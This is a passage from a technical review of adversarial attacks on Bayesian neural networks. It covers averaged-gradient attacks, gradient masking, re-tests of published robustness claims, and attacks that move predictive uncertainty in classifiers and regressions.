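Attacks are also harder to detect when legitimate users supply more of the batch. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches in which 20 images were attacked, but only 35% of those in which 10 were. The variance discrepancy alone detected 78% of the batches with 10 attacked images. Zhou and colleagues recommend larger batches when attacks are rare. They present USAD as a monitor that alerts an operator to look more closely, because harmless changes in the incoming images can also trigger it and an alarm does not identify which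 images were altered.

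## Attacking an averaged prediction correctly, and what re-tests found

Carlini and Wagner fooled a dropout network by attacking many sampled networks at once. An attacker can likewise run PGD with gradients from several posterior samples to change the label that a Bayesian neural network (BNN) predicts. There are two ways to combine these gradients, and only one attacks the averaged prediction. Several papers that reported robust BNNs used the other, and errors in their code weakened the attacks further.

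### The loss of the average and the average loss

Suppose that $M$ posterior samples give the true class the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with mean $\bar{p}$. The predictor chooses its label from the averaged probabilities, so the attacker should raise the loss of the average, $-\log \bar{p}$. The tempting alternative is the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log p_i \;\ge\; -\log \bar{p}.$$

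The inequality holds because the negative logarithm is convex. The average loss can therefore be very high while the averaged prediction is still right. The table shows two altered versions of an image in a two-class problem, each run through three posterior samples.

| Probabilities of the true class | Average loss | Averaged probability | Loss of the average | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
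| 0.98, 0.98, 0.000001 | 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.43 | Correct |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The attacker needs to change the averaged prediction, but maximising the average loss leads to an input that makes one sample almost certain of the wrong class. In the three-sample example, that sample adds 13.8 to the sum of the losses. A single sample can add any amount of loss, but with three samples it can lower the averaged probability of the correct class by at most 1/3.

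The gradients differ in the same way. The gradient of the loss of the average is

$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar{p}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x(-\log p_i),$$

so each sample counts in proportion to the probability it still gives the true class. The gradient of the average loss weights all samples equally. In a two-class logistic model, the derivative of a sample's loss with respect to its score has size $1 - p_i$. For the first row of the table, that is 0.02 for the two samples that are still right and almost 1 for the one that is wrong. With equal weights, the wrong sample contributes 50 times as much as either of the others, and the attack keeps pushing a network that has already changed its answer. With the correct weights, each of the samples that are still right contributes about 20,000 times as much as the wrong one.

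### Gradients that round to zero

Programmers wrote the standard attack packages for point predictors that output raw class scores, so the packages apply the softmax themselves when they compute the loss. A BNN has to apply the softmax before it averages, and its output is already a set of probabilities. If a researcher passes these probabilities to such a package, it applies the softmax a second time. A ten-class prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 then becomes

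$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0} = \frac{2.72}{11.72} \approx 0.23,$$

and each of the other nine classes gets 0.085. The loss can now vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss runs from zero to infinity.

Feng and colleagues found this double softmax in the code of every paper they re-examined. They say it weakens attacks by making the class probabilities more uniform. It is hard to judge how much it weakens them on its own, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, and with two classes the second softmax would not change that sign in exact arithmetic.

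Very large scores cause a more serious problem, however, because computers do not use exact arithmetic. If the true class's score is 200 higher than any other, the softmax should give each other class a probability of about $10^{-87}$, but single-precision numbers, the usual format in deep learning, cannot represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient is exactly zero. In this failure, called gradient masking, FGSM leaves the image unchanged even if a small alteration would have changed the label.

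Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces the gap from 200 to 2. With two classes, the softmax then gives the top class a probability of 0.88, and the gradient reappears. Feng and colleagues used this rescaling to find adversarial images, then tested them on the unscaled network.

Däubener, Frank and colleagues had run into the same problem earlier. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), they trained BNNs modelled on those of Carbone and colleagues and found that the probability of the correct class often effectively reached 1, so they could not calculate gradients. They switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss, which avoids the softmax by comparing raw scores.

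### Random noise that did more damage than PGD

Carbone and colleagues tested whether real networks benefit from the cancelling gradients that their theory predicts. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons using HMC, and another network using variational inference. They attacked 500 images at radius 0.1, averaging the loss gradients of 250 posterior samples, and ran PGD for 15 steps. For comparison, they randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at each pixel. The table gives robust accuracy.

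| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues concluded that the vanishing gradient had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. But a robust model has to withstand every permitted change, including random ones, so by their own figures the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST was at most 85.0%.

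Gradient attacks that do worse than guessing are also a typical symptom of masking. Another is that PGD, normally a much stronger attack than FGSM, did less damage in three of the four rows.

The same paper compared more than 1,000 networks of different designs. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust, but among HMC networks accuracy and robustness rose together. This comparison used FGSM with the same kind of averaged gradient, and a different attack strength for each training method, so masking could have affected it too.

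In an earlier version of their extended paper, Bortolussi and colleagues reported that FGSM and PGD did work on deep ensembles and on the same architecture trained by ordinary gradient descent, which is some evidence that the attacks were not useless in general. They took these results to mean that averaging alone is not enough for robustness and that the posterior made the difference. Alternatively, only the BNNs may have had scores large enough for the gradients to round to zero.

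### Attacks that avoid the posterior's gradient

One way to check for masking is to attack without the model's gradient. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) tried three methods at radius 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST.

- A zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from differences. It changes the input slightly, queries the BNN, and records how much the loss changes. FGSM or PGD then uses the estimate.
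- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to reproduce the BNN's predicted probabilities and runs PGD on this copy.
- A genetic attack starts with a random population of permitted changes and scores each by the loss it causes. It draws random pairs, keeps the better of each pair, combines the winners and randomly mutates some of the results. After many generations, it returns the best change.

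On MNIST, HMC networks with one hidden layer had a robust accuracy of about 95% against five steps of PGD. The genetic attack succeeded on up to 40% of the images on which PGD had failed, which would reduce robust accuracy to about 57%. The surrogate attack also did considerably better than PGD, even though it does not query the BNN during its search. The zeroth-order attack did about as well as PGD. On FashionMNIST, the genetic attack again worked best against HMC, by up to 30%, but PGD worked best against the other inference methods.

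Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to the vanishing gradient of accurate posteriors, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern. An attack that uses gradients from a copy of the model should beat one that uses the model's own gradients only if the model's own are uninformative. The zeroth-order attack could fail for the same reason as PGD, because it relies on differences in the loss, and these are zero if the computer rounds the loss to a constant.

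Their results do contain some evidence for HMC. At the same radius, PGD reduced networks trained with SWAG to about 10%. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through near its end, so its posterior is close to a point predictor. The HMC networks held up much better, even against the genetic attack, but that attack searches randomly over 784 pixels and can easily miss adversarial inputs that a working gradient attack would find.

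To reduce computation, Däubener and colleagues set every weight of a BNN to its posterior mean, which gives a point predictor, ran FGSM on that predictor, and tested the resulting images on the BNN. At radii from 0.05 to 0.25, this worked about as well as FGSM with gradients from five posterior samples on MNIST, or seven on FashionMNIST. Attacking a batch of MNIST images took 88 milliseconds, compared with 366 for five samples. PGD on the mean network worked less well because it exploited peculiarities of that one network. On MNIST, PGD run on the BNN itself was stronger with only two samples per step.

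Images made to fool the mean network also fool the BNN, which suggests that variational posteriors stay close to their mean, so their samples share its weaknesses. Attacking the mean network is therefore a useful check on variational BNNs when their own gradients look suspicious. It makes less sense for a posterior with several separate peaks, because a network built by averaging weights from different peaks may classify poorly.

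### Corrected attacks on published models

Feng et al. repeated the experiments of four papers after correcting the code. For the networks from Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al., they attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, removed the second softmax and rescaled the scores. They also increased PGD to 40 steps.

| Inference method, MNIST | Clean accuracy in the re-test | FGSM, reported (radius 0.1) | FGSM, re-test (radius 0.3) | PGD, reported (radius 0.1) | PGD, re-test (radius 0.3) |
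|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Robust accuracy fell from 97.0% to 2.19% in the re-test, but the radius also tripled, from 0.1 to 0.3. Feng and colleagues print the reported and re-tested figures side by side without a radius, and give the 0.3 only in an appendix. The fall therefore combines the effect of the corrections with that of a larger permitted change. The re-test shows that these HMC networks have almost no robustness at 0.3, the standard MNIST radius, but it does not give their robust accuracy at 0.1, where the original claim was made.

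Smith and Gal's experiment on cat and dog photographs had different faults. Their network contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale each layer's values using a mean and variance. During training, these come from the current batch, and afterwards they should be fixed. Smith and Gal left the layers in training mode and ran clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so the batch statistics could reveal which kind of image the network was processing.

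The code also wrongly clipped the noisy images' pixels to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran from 0 to 255, which removed most of the picture and made the images nearly identical. The network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them, so a detector accepted them and rejected clean and attacked images alike. Since the noisy images counted as harmless inputs, this made the detector look better than it was.

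Feng and colleagues corrected these faults and the double softmax, then repeated the ten-step PGD attack at the original radius of 10/255. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more, so the detector did no better than chance. Epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. A stronger attack first targeted the network with dropout off, then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on. It reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

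The fourth paper, *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021), proposes a defence that adds a penalty to BNN training. Its test took each gradient from a single random posterior sample. A similar weakness had already made test results misleading for Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained BNN. Zhang and colleagues also used a PGD step size of 10,000 according to the text of Feng and colleagues, or 100,000 according to the code they reproduce. A step should normally be smaller than the radius. With such large steps, every pixel jumps to one end of its permitted range, so PGD cannot make the small adjustments that normally make it stronger than FGSM.

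| Attack on the MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues | Radius | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.16 | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| PGD, 15 steps | 0.16 | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| PGD, 15 steps | 0.3 | 3.64% | 0.04% |

Feng and colleagues give a radius of 0.16 in their text for both tests in the first two rows, but their table labels the corrected test 0.10. Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit at 0.16. But even under the faulty PGD attack, robust accuracy was only 11%, so the dispute is about whether the penalty gave a modest improvement.

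Feng and colleagues name two other 2021 papers, one by Uchendu and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues, that claim variational BNNs are more robust than point predictors. Neither group released code, so nobody can check whether they made the same mistakes.

### Four posteriors and a point predictor under the same attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own models, using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference. Ordinary variational inference fits a distribution over the weights, while function-space variational inference chooses that distribution by the functions it produces. The function-space method gives some of the best uncertainty estimates for BNNs. They trained both the four-layer convolutional network and an 18-layer one, but didn't use HMC for the 18-layer network.

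The final prediction averaged 100 posterior samples. The table gives robust accuracy for the small network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and for the large network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, radius 0.3: FGSM | PGD | FashionMNIST, radius 0.1: FGSM | PGD | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255: FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44% | 0.57% | 32.79% | 6.73% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.19% | 0.52% | 18.45% | 5.37% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
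| Variational | 2.60% | 0.64% | 13.95% | 5.50% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational | 41.94% | 0.60% | 23.93% | 5.45% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Point predictor | 37.18% | 1.10% | 34.73% | 8.02% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

PGD reduced every model's accuracy to below the 10% expected from random guessing. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the point predictor did slightly better than all four BNNs, but the differences are too small to matter at such low accuracy.

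Under PGD, function-space variational inference and the point predictor differ by less than half a percentage point in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested a substantial gain in robustness, since function-space variational inference kept 43.85% accuracy and the point predictor 23.95%.

Almost any undefended model fails at the standard radii, so a limited advantage might show only at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over a range of smaller radii, varying the prior variance, the learning rate and the length of training. Robust accuracy depended heavily on these choices and on the random seed, but BNNs showed no marked advantage. This agrees with Blaas's earlier negative result for HMC.

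The choice of prior may matter more than whether a model has a posterior. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, varied the prior of a three-layer variational network. A narrow prior made the output change more slowly with the input, which improved robustness but prevented the network from fitting the data well. A wide prior had the opposite effect. Penalizing large weights in a point predictor can produce the same trade-off.

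The HMC chain that Feng and colleagues describe was short and may have explored only a small region of the posterior. It discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 simulation steps of size 0.001 for each, or 4,000 steps in all. Izmailov and colleagues used about 70,000 steps per sample on CIFAR-10, although the networks and step sizes differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. If the chain did stay in a small region, its samples would resemble one another, and their average would behave much like a point predictor. The result shows that HMC as people can readily run it gives no protection at these radii, but it is weaker evidence about the exact posterior.

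### Rejecting attacked and unfamiliar images

The second task was to use uncertainty to reject attacked images. Half the test images were clean and half were attacked. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain 0% to 99% of images in steps of 1%, measuring accuracy on the remaining images at each step. They call the average of these accuracies the average selective accuracy.

Suppose the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly, with equal numbers of each. Accuracy is 50% when nothing is rejected. It stays at 50% if a detector rejects images at random, so that detector scores 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, which raises accuracy to 100% once half of all images are rejected. The worst possible detector rejects the clean images first, which lowers accuracy to 0% at the same point. Feng and colleagues give the scores of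 these two detectors as 87.5% and 12.5%.

These two limits assume that accuracy changes along a straight line, which is not quite right. If a perfect detector rejects 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 67% and not 75%. For a rejected share $r$ of up to a half, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ with the best detector and $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$ with the worst. The exact limits are therefore

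$$0.5 + 0.5\ln 2 \approx 84.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 15.3\%.$$

This matters for reading the results, because a score of about 15% means that the detector failed completely.

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to attack the label and the uncertainty together. It first takes 40 PGD steps that push the prediction away from the model's original answer, so it doesn't need the true label. It then takes 40 more steps from the resulting image to lower the total uncertainty, staying within the permitted radius of the original image. They found this stronger than 80 steps against either accuracy alone or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

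The third task was to detect semantic shift, meaning images from outside the classes the model was trained on. Half the test images came from another dataset: pictures of clothing for the MNIST model, digits for the FashionMNIST model, and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model. The model should reject these images, because any label it gives them is wrong. The attacker altered only these images, to make the model less uncertain about them.

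| Dataset and radius | Method | Attacked images: PGD | Attacked images: PGD+ | Foreign images: no attack | Foreign images: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| | Variational | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| | Function-space variational | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | HMC | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
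| | Monte Carlo dropout | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| | Variational | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| | Function-space variational | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Monte Carlo dropout | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| | Variational | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| | Function-space variational | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Without an attack, all the models detected foreign images well, and on MNIST almost perfectly. After the attack, the three approximate methods rejected mostly the images they should have accepted, and their scores on CIFAR-10 were the lowest possible. A monitoring system built on these scores would have blocked legitimate users and let the foreign images through.

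Ordinary PGD, which targets only the label, brought most detectors' scores well below 50%. Pushing an image well past the decision boundary lowered the uncertainty even though the attack didn't target it, as in the dropout tests by Feinman and colleagues. FGSM left detection scores between 62% and 89% because predictions on its images stayed more uncertain than those on clean images.

HMC was the exception. It scored 60.2% on MNIST under PGD+, so its uncertainty was still somewhat informative. Feng and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that all methods came close to the minimum. On foreign images, HMC did slightly worse than random rejection but far better than the other methods. Its wrong answers were also less confident. Under PGD+ on MNIST, its average loss on accepted images was 4.45, compared with 10 or more for the other methods.

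The same HMC network kept only 0.57% robust accuracy, so a better posterior seems to help more with uncertainty than with predicting the label. Its advantage on uncertainty may partly reflect lower confidence overall, because its average loss on clean images was 0.20, compared with almost zero for the others. The attack may also have been less effective against HMC because it used only ten posterior samples at each step. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more samples to break the models, but a stronger attack might still lower the HMC scores in particular.

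### The untested claim at radius 0.1

In a 2024 revision of their paper, Bortolussi and colleagues replaced the image experiments that had drawn criticism. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, at radius 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy was 91.4% on clean images and 86.4% under PGD. They report that BNNs were generally more robust than ordinary networks to all three attacks.

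Feng and colleagues re-tested the earlier figures of 96.0% and 97.0%, which came from a different network, and not these experiments. The 86.4% has therefore not been refuted, but there are reasons to doubt it. The revised paper still defines the attack as the sign of the averaged loss gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded little more often than FGSM against the BNNs, whereas PGD was always far stronger than FGSM in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

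To address the suspicion of masking, Bortolussi and colleagues added a gradient-free attack. It was also much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks, and BNNs trained with HMC resisted it better than those trained with variational inference. However, they used a zeroth-order attack, the only method that Yuan and colleagues had found no more effective than PGD against HMC networks. The genetic and surrogate attacks had been more effective and would have been a harder test.

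One reason to take the claim seriously is that the revised posterior may have been considerably more varied than the one Feng and colleagues successfully attacked. HMC samples vary more when the simulated particle travels further between them, and that distance depends on the number of steps times the step size. This product was $20 \times 0.025 = 0.5$ in the revised experiment, while Feng and colleagues used $20 \times 0.001 = 0.02$ for their own network. Running PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction against the revised experiment's HMC networks, at radius 0.1, would settle much of the disagreement. Nobody seems to have published such a test or a reply to the criticism.

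### How to check an attack

Based on the errors they found, Feng and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a Bayesian predictor attack the loss of the averaged prediction, apply the softmax only once, and hold the normalisation layers fixed while leaving dropout and other random parts on. They also recommend checking that the gradients do not shrink to zero during an attack meant to lower accuracy.

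If the model still looks robust, they recommend increasing the radius. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the most common class. If a model keeps a high accuracy at this radius, the attack is broken. Another simple check is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size, as Carbone and colleagues did, and to treat it as a warning if the noise fools the model more often.

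Next, the tester can remove the randomness by fixing one or a few samples of the weights from the posterior and attacking the resulting deterministic network. If PGD still fails, a stronger standard test such as AutoAttack may succeed. If the system also uses uncertainty, the attack has to target both the label and the uncertainty, as PGD+ does.

Later papers have followed this advice unevenly. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which proposes a BNN that needs about as much computation as a single network, supports its CIFAR-10 robustness claim with FGSM attacks alone. The CIFAR-10 results above show that a large lead under FGSM can disappear under PGD.

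*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applied FGSM to several MNIST models at radii up to 0.05. Its BNN was the most accurate at the smallest radii, but its accuracy fell sharply at larger ones. The early lead is weak evidence of robustness, because Feng and colleagues found that the seed and training settings affect results most at small radii. *Epistemic Deep Learning* also ran PGD, but with ten steps of 1/255, so no pixel could change by more than about 0.04.

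Arce and colleagues did test their Bayesian defences against PGD+, and also against an attack that raises the predictive entropy. Their separate work on attacks provides some independent support for the result on foreign images. They trained a variational BNN on MNIST and altered images of letters to make the network less uncertain about them. Stronger alterations lowered the entropy further, but raising the entropy of ordinary digits was easier. Feng and colleagues altered only the foreign images, so an attacker who could also alter the legitimate ones would probably do more damage.

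## Attacks that reshape the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ works only on classifiers, but many Bayesian models are regressions, whose users may rely on a mean, an expected profit or the probability of a large loss. The two attacks by Arce and colleagues also work on regressions. One targets a chosen average, and the other targets the whole predictive distribution.

### Moving an average to a target

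Many quantities that people take from a prediction are averages of some function $g$ under the posterior predictive distribution. If $g(x', y) = y$, the average is the predictive mean. If $g$ is 1 when $y$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, it is the probability of exceeding the threshold. Write $\mu(x')$ for the average at the altered input $x'$ and $G$ for the attacker's target. The attack minimises $J(x') = (\mu(x') - G)^2$ within the radius, and its gradient is a product of two factors:

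$$\nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G\big)\,\nabla \mu(x'), \qquad \nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'}\, g(x', y) + g(x', y)\, \nabla_{x'} \log p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

The first factor is the remaining distance to the target, and the second is how fast the average changes with the input. The logarithm term appears because changing the input also changes the probability of each outcome $y$. Usually neither factor has a closed form, so the attacker draws weights from the posterior, draws outcomes from the model with those weights, and estimates both factors from the samples.

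The two estimates need separate samples. Suppose a coin gives $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, so the square of its mean is 0. One toss multiplied by itself always gives 1, but the products of two separate tosses average 0. With independent samples for each factor, the gradient estimate is correct on average, and the attacker can take many small steps with it, as in PGD. The attack is white-box because the attacker must be able to differentiate the model's likelihood, although Arce and colleagues stress that it needs only samples from the posterior.

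Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, posed a very similar problem for time series, attacking neural networks that output a probability distribution for each future step. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives the attacker's objective as bringing the average of a statistic of the forecast path as close as possible to a target, within a limit on how much the input can change. For share prices, the statistic could be the payoff of an option to buy. If the forecast is Gaussian with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, an option to buy at 100 has an expected payoff of about 2. An attacker who doubles the standard deviation doubles the expected payoff to about 4 without moving the mean.

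Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked probabilistic forecasters by differentiating through their Monte Carlo samples, and found small input changes that were effective for stock trading and electricity consumption. Such a forecaster need not have a posterior over its weights. The paper also extends the method to a "Bayesian setting", which here means forecasts conditioned on some future observations as well as past ones.

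### Matching a whole distribution

In the second attack, the attacker picks a distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises the KL divergence from it to the posterior predictive distribution. The gradient contains a ratio of two posterior averages:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_{x'}\, p(y \mid x', w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]}\right].$$

Replacing both averages with sample averages gives a biased estimate, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the numerator is always 1, and the probability averaged in the denominator is 0.2 for half the posterior and 0.8 for the other half. The true ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$.

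| Posterior samples per estimate | Average estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 2.24 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

With one sample per estimate, the formula becomes the gradient of the average loss. Several published tests of BNNs had mistakenly used this gradient instead of the gradient of the loss of the average prediction.

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. The base level uses $M_0$ samples, and each higher level doubles the number. At each of these higher levels, the algorithm computes the ratio from all the samples and from each half separately, then subtracts the average of the two half-sample ratios from the full-sample ratio. This difference estimates the correction from doubling the sample size. In the example, the first correction averages $2.56 - 3.13 = -0.57$. Adding all the corrections to the base estimate would give the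 exact value, but there are infinitely many.

The algorithm therefore picks a level $\ell$ at random, with probability proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$, and divides that level's correction by the probability of picking it. A correction picked one time in ten is multiplied by ten, so the estimate is right on average. The expected number of samples per draw is finite if $\tau > 1$, and is about $2.2\,M_0$ when $\tau = 1.5$.

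If the predictor always averages the same 100 networks and the attacker has them, the attacker can compute the ratio exactly and doesn't need the correction. The correction matters when the samples approximate a posterior that the attacker cannot average over exactly.

### Linear regression in closed form

In Bayesian linear regression, the attacker can solve the first problem without any sampling. The predictive mean is $\bar{w} \cdot x$, where $\bar{w}$ is the posterior mean of the coefficients. If the attacker adds a shift $r$ with Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$, the mean changes by $\bar{w} \cdot r$, and

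$$|\bar{w} \cdot r| \;\le\; \epsilon\, \|\bar{w}\|_2.$$

The best shift points along $\bar{w}$ if the attacker wants a higher prediction, or directly against it for a lower one. With coefficients of $-1$ and 2, the length of $\bar{w}$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so a shift within a radius of 0.2 can move the mean by at most 0.45. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the limit is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, here $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. The best attack under that norm is the FGSM step.

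This limit doesn't depend on the spread of the posterior. With a zero-centred prior that treats all coefficients alike, $\bar{w}$ is also the solution of ridge regression, a point predictor with a penalty on large coefficients. An attacker can therefore move the two models' means by the same amount.

### Which part of the variance can move

If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known and constant, the predictive variance of the Bayesian model is

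$$\underbrace{x^\top S\, x}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $S$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. The input appears only in the epistemic term, so an attacker can change nothing else, and more training data leaves less to change. Take uncorrelated inputs, noise and input variances of 1 and a standard normal prior. After 700 training points, the epistemic variance at a distance $d$ from the centre of the data is about $d^2/701$. To quadruple the total variance, the attacker would have to move the input about 46 standard deviations from the centre. With only ten training points, the distance falls to about 5.7.

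Arce and colleagues therefore demonstrated this attack on ten data points, where most of the altered inputs moved away from the training data. A radius of 1 was still too small to reach a target with four times the variance. They also report that the variance can rise even with 1,000 data points if two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, because the data then provide little information about one direction. In that example, the formula allows an increase of only about 5% at a radius of 2.

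They state that altering the inputs cannot change aleatoric uncertainty. That holds for constant noise but not in general. Many regression networks estimate the noise level from the input, so an attacker can move the input to where the model predicts more noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of $e^{x/2}$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1.39 quadruples its variance, however much training data there was. Classifiers have the same weakness, because the entropy of each network's class probabilities depends on the image.

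### Wine, buildings and houses

Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regressions on three public datasets. The models predicted the quality of 4,898 white wines, the heating load of 768 buildings and the median house value of 20,640 groups of homes in California. The target of the first attack was twice the average response in the training data. The target of the second was a Gaussian with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction.

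| Dataset | Distance of the mean from its target: no attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | KL divergence from the target distribution: no attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Houses | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The distances fit the closed-form limit well. On wine, the mean moved by about 1.9 at radius 0.2 and 4.6 at radius 0.5, or slightly more than 9 per unit of radius in both cases.

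On houses, the second attack seems to have matched the target mean but left the variance almost unchanged. A Gaussian prediction with the target mean but a quarter of the target variance gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{4} + 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.81$, close to the 0.82 in the table. The larger radius brought no further gain, as the variance formula predicts for a model with constant noise and thousands of training points.

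Some of the targets would also be easy to notice. The wine scores run from 3 to 8, so a simple range check would catch a target of twice the average, which is nearly 12.

A more realistic test applied a BNN with three hidden neurons, sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC, to the wine data. In this scenario, a winery reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency, which values a bottle at $e^{y^2/100}$ minus the production cost, where $y$ is the quality. The expected value was about 1.4 with the true measurements, and a change of radius 0.5 raised it to the target of 3. A one-step attack modelled on FGSM needed a larger radius and was less stable.

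Attacking the whole distribution at radius 0.7 raised the probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. When Arce and colleagues instead limited the sum of the absolute changes to 0.3, the attack altered only six of the eleven measurements, and one of them accounted for more than half of the total change. They suggest that a defender could use such an attack to find which measurements most need protection.

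### Attackers with partial knowledge

The same experiment tested attackers who had incomplete information. Before the attack, the expected value was about 1.6 below the target of 3. At radius 0.5, attackers who did not know the network's architecture still got as close to the target as those with full knowledge. Attackers with a third of the training data ended 0.73 away. Those who knew only the seven most predictive measurements ended 0.43 away, and those who knew only the seven least predictive ended 1.36 away, only slightly closer than before the attack.

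An attacker can also handle this ignorance by putting a prior on several candidate models and attacking their average. The only extra operation in each gradient step is drawing a model at random.

In simulated linear regression, an attacker with a different prior and a different dataset from the same source could still move the mean, but could not raise the variance at any radius. A plausible reason is that any sample from the source gives similar coefficients, and thus a similar direction of attack on the mean, whereas epistemic variance depends more on which points the defender trained on. Keeping the training data secret may therefore protect a regression's uncertainty estimates better than its mean predictions.

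### Raising and lowering a classifier's entropy

To attack uncertainty in classification, Arce and colleagues let $g$ be a vector with a 1 for the sampled class and 0s elsewhere. Its average is the vector of class probabilities, and a target of 0.1 for each of the ten digits gives the highest possible entropy.

The test on MNIST digits and notMNIST letters used a variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Attacks within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly, raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for telling digits from letters. When only the lowest-entropy images from an equal mixture of digits and letters were kept, attacks sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold. Matching the whole distribution worked better than targeting the average on digits, and about equally well on letters.

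They don't explain why raising the digits' entropy was easier than lowering the letters', but the averaging probably contributes. Suppose that in a two-class problem, ten posterior samples all give the same class a probability of 0.99, so the entropy is 0.08 bits. If the attacker makes one sample equally confident in the other class, the averaged probability falls to 0.89 and the entropy rises to 0.49 bits. To lower the entropy of an unfamiliar image to 0.08 bits, the attacker has to make all ten samples confident in the same class. The averaging gives only limited protection. At the much larger radius of 0.3 per pixel, Feng and colleagues lowered the uncertainty of foreign images enough to make most detectors fail.

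### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

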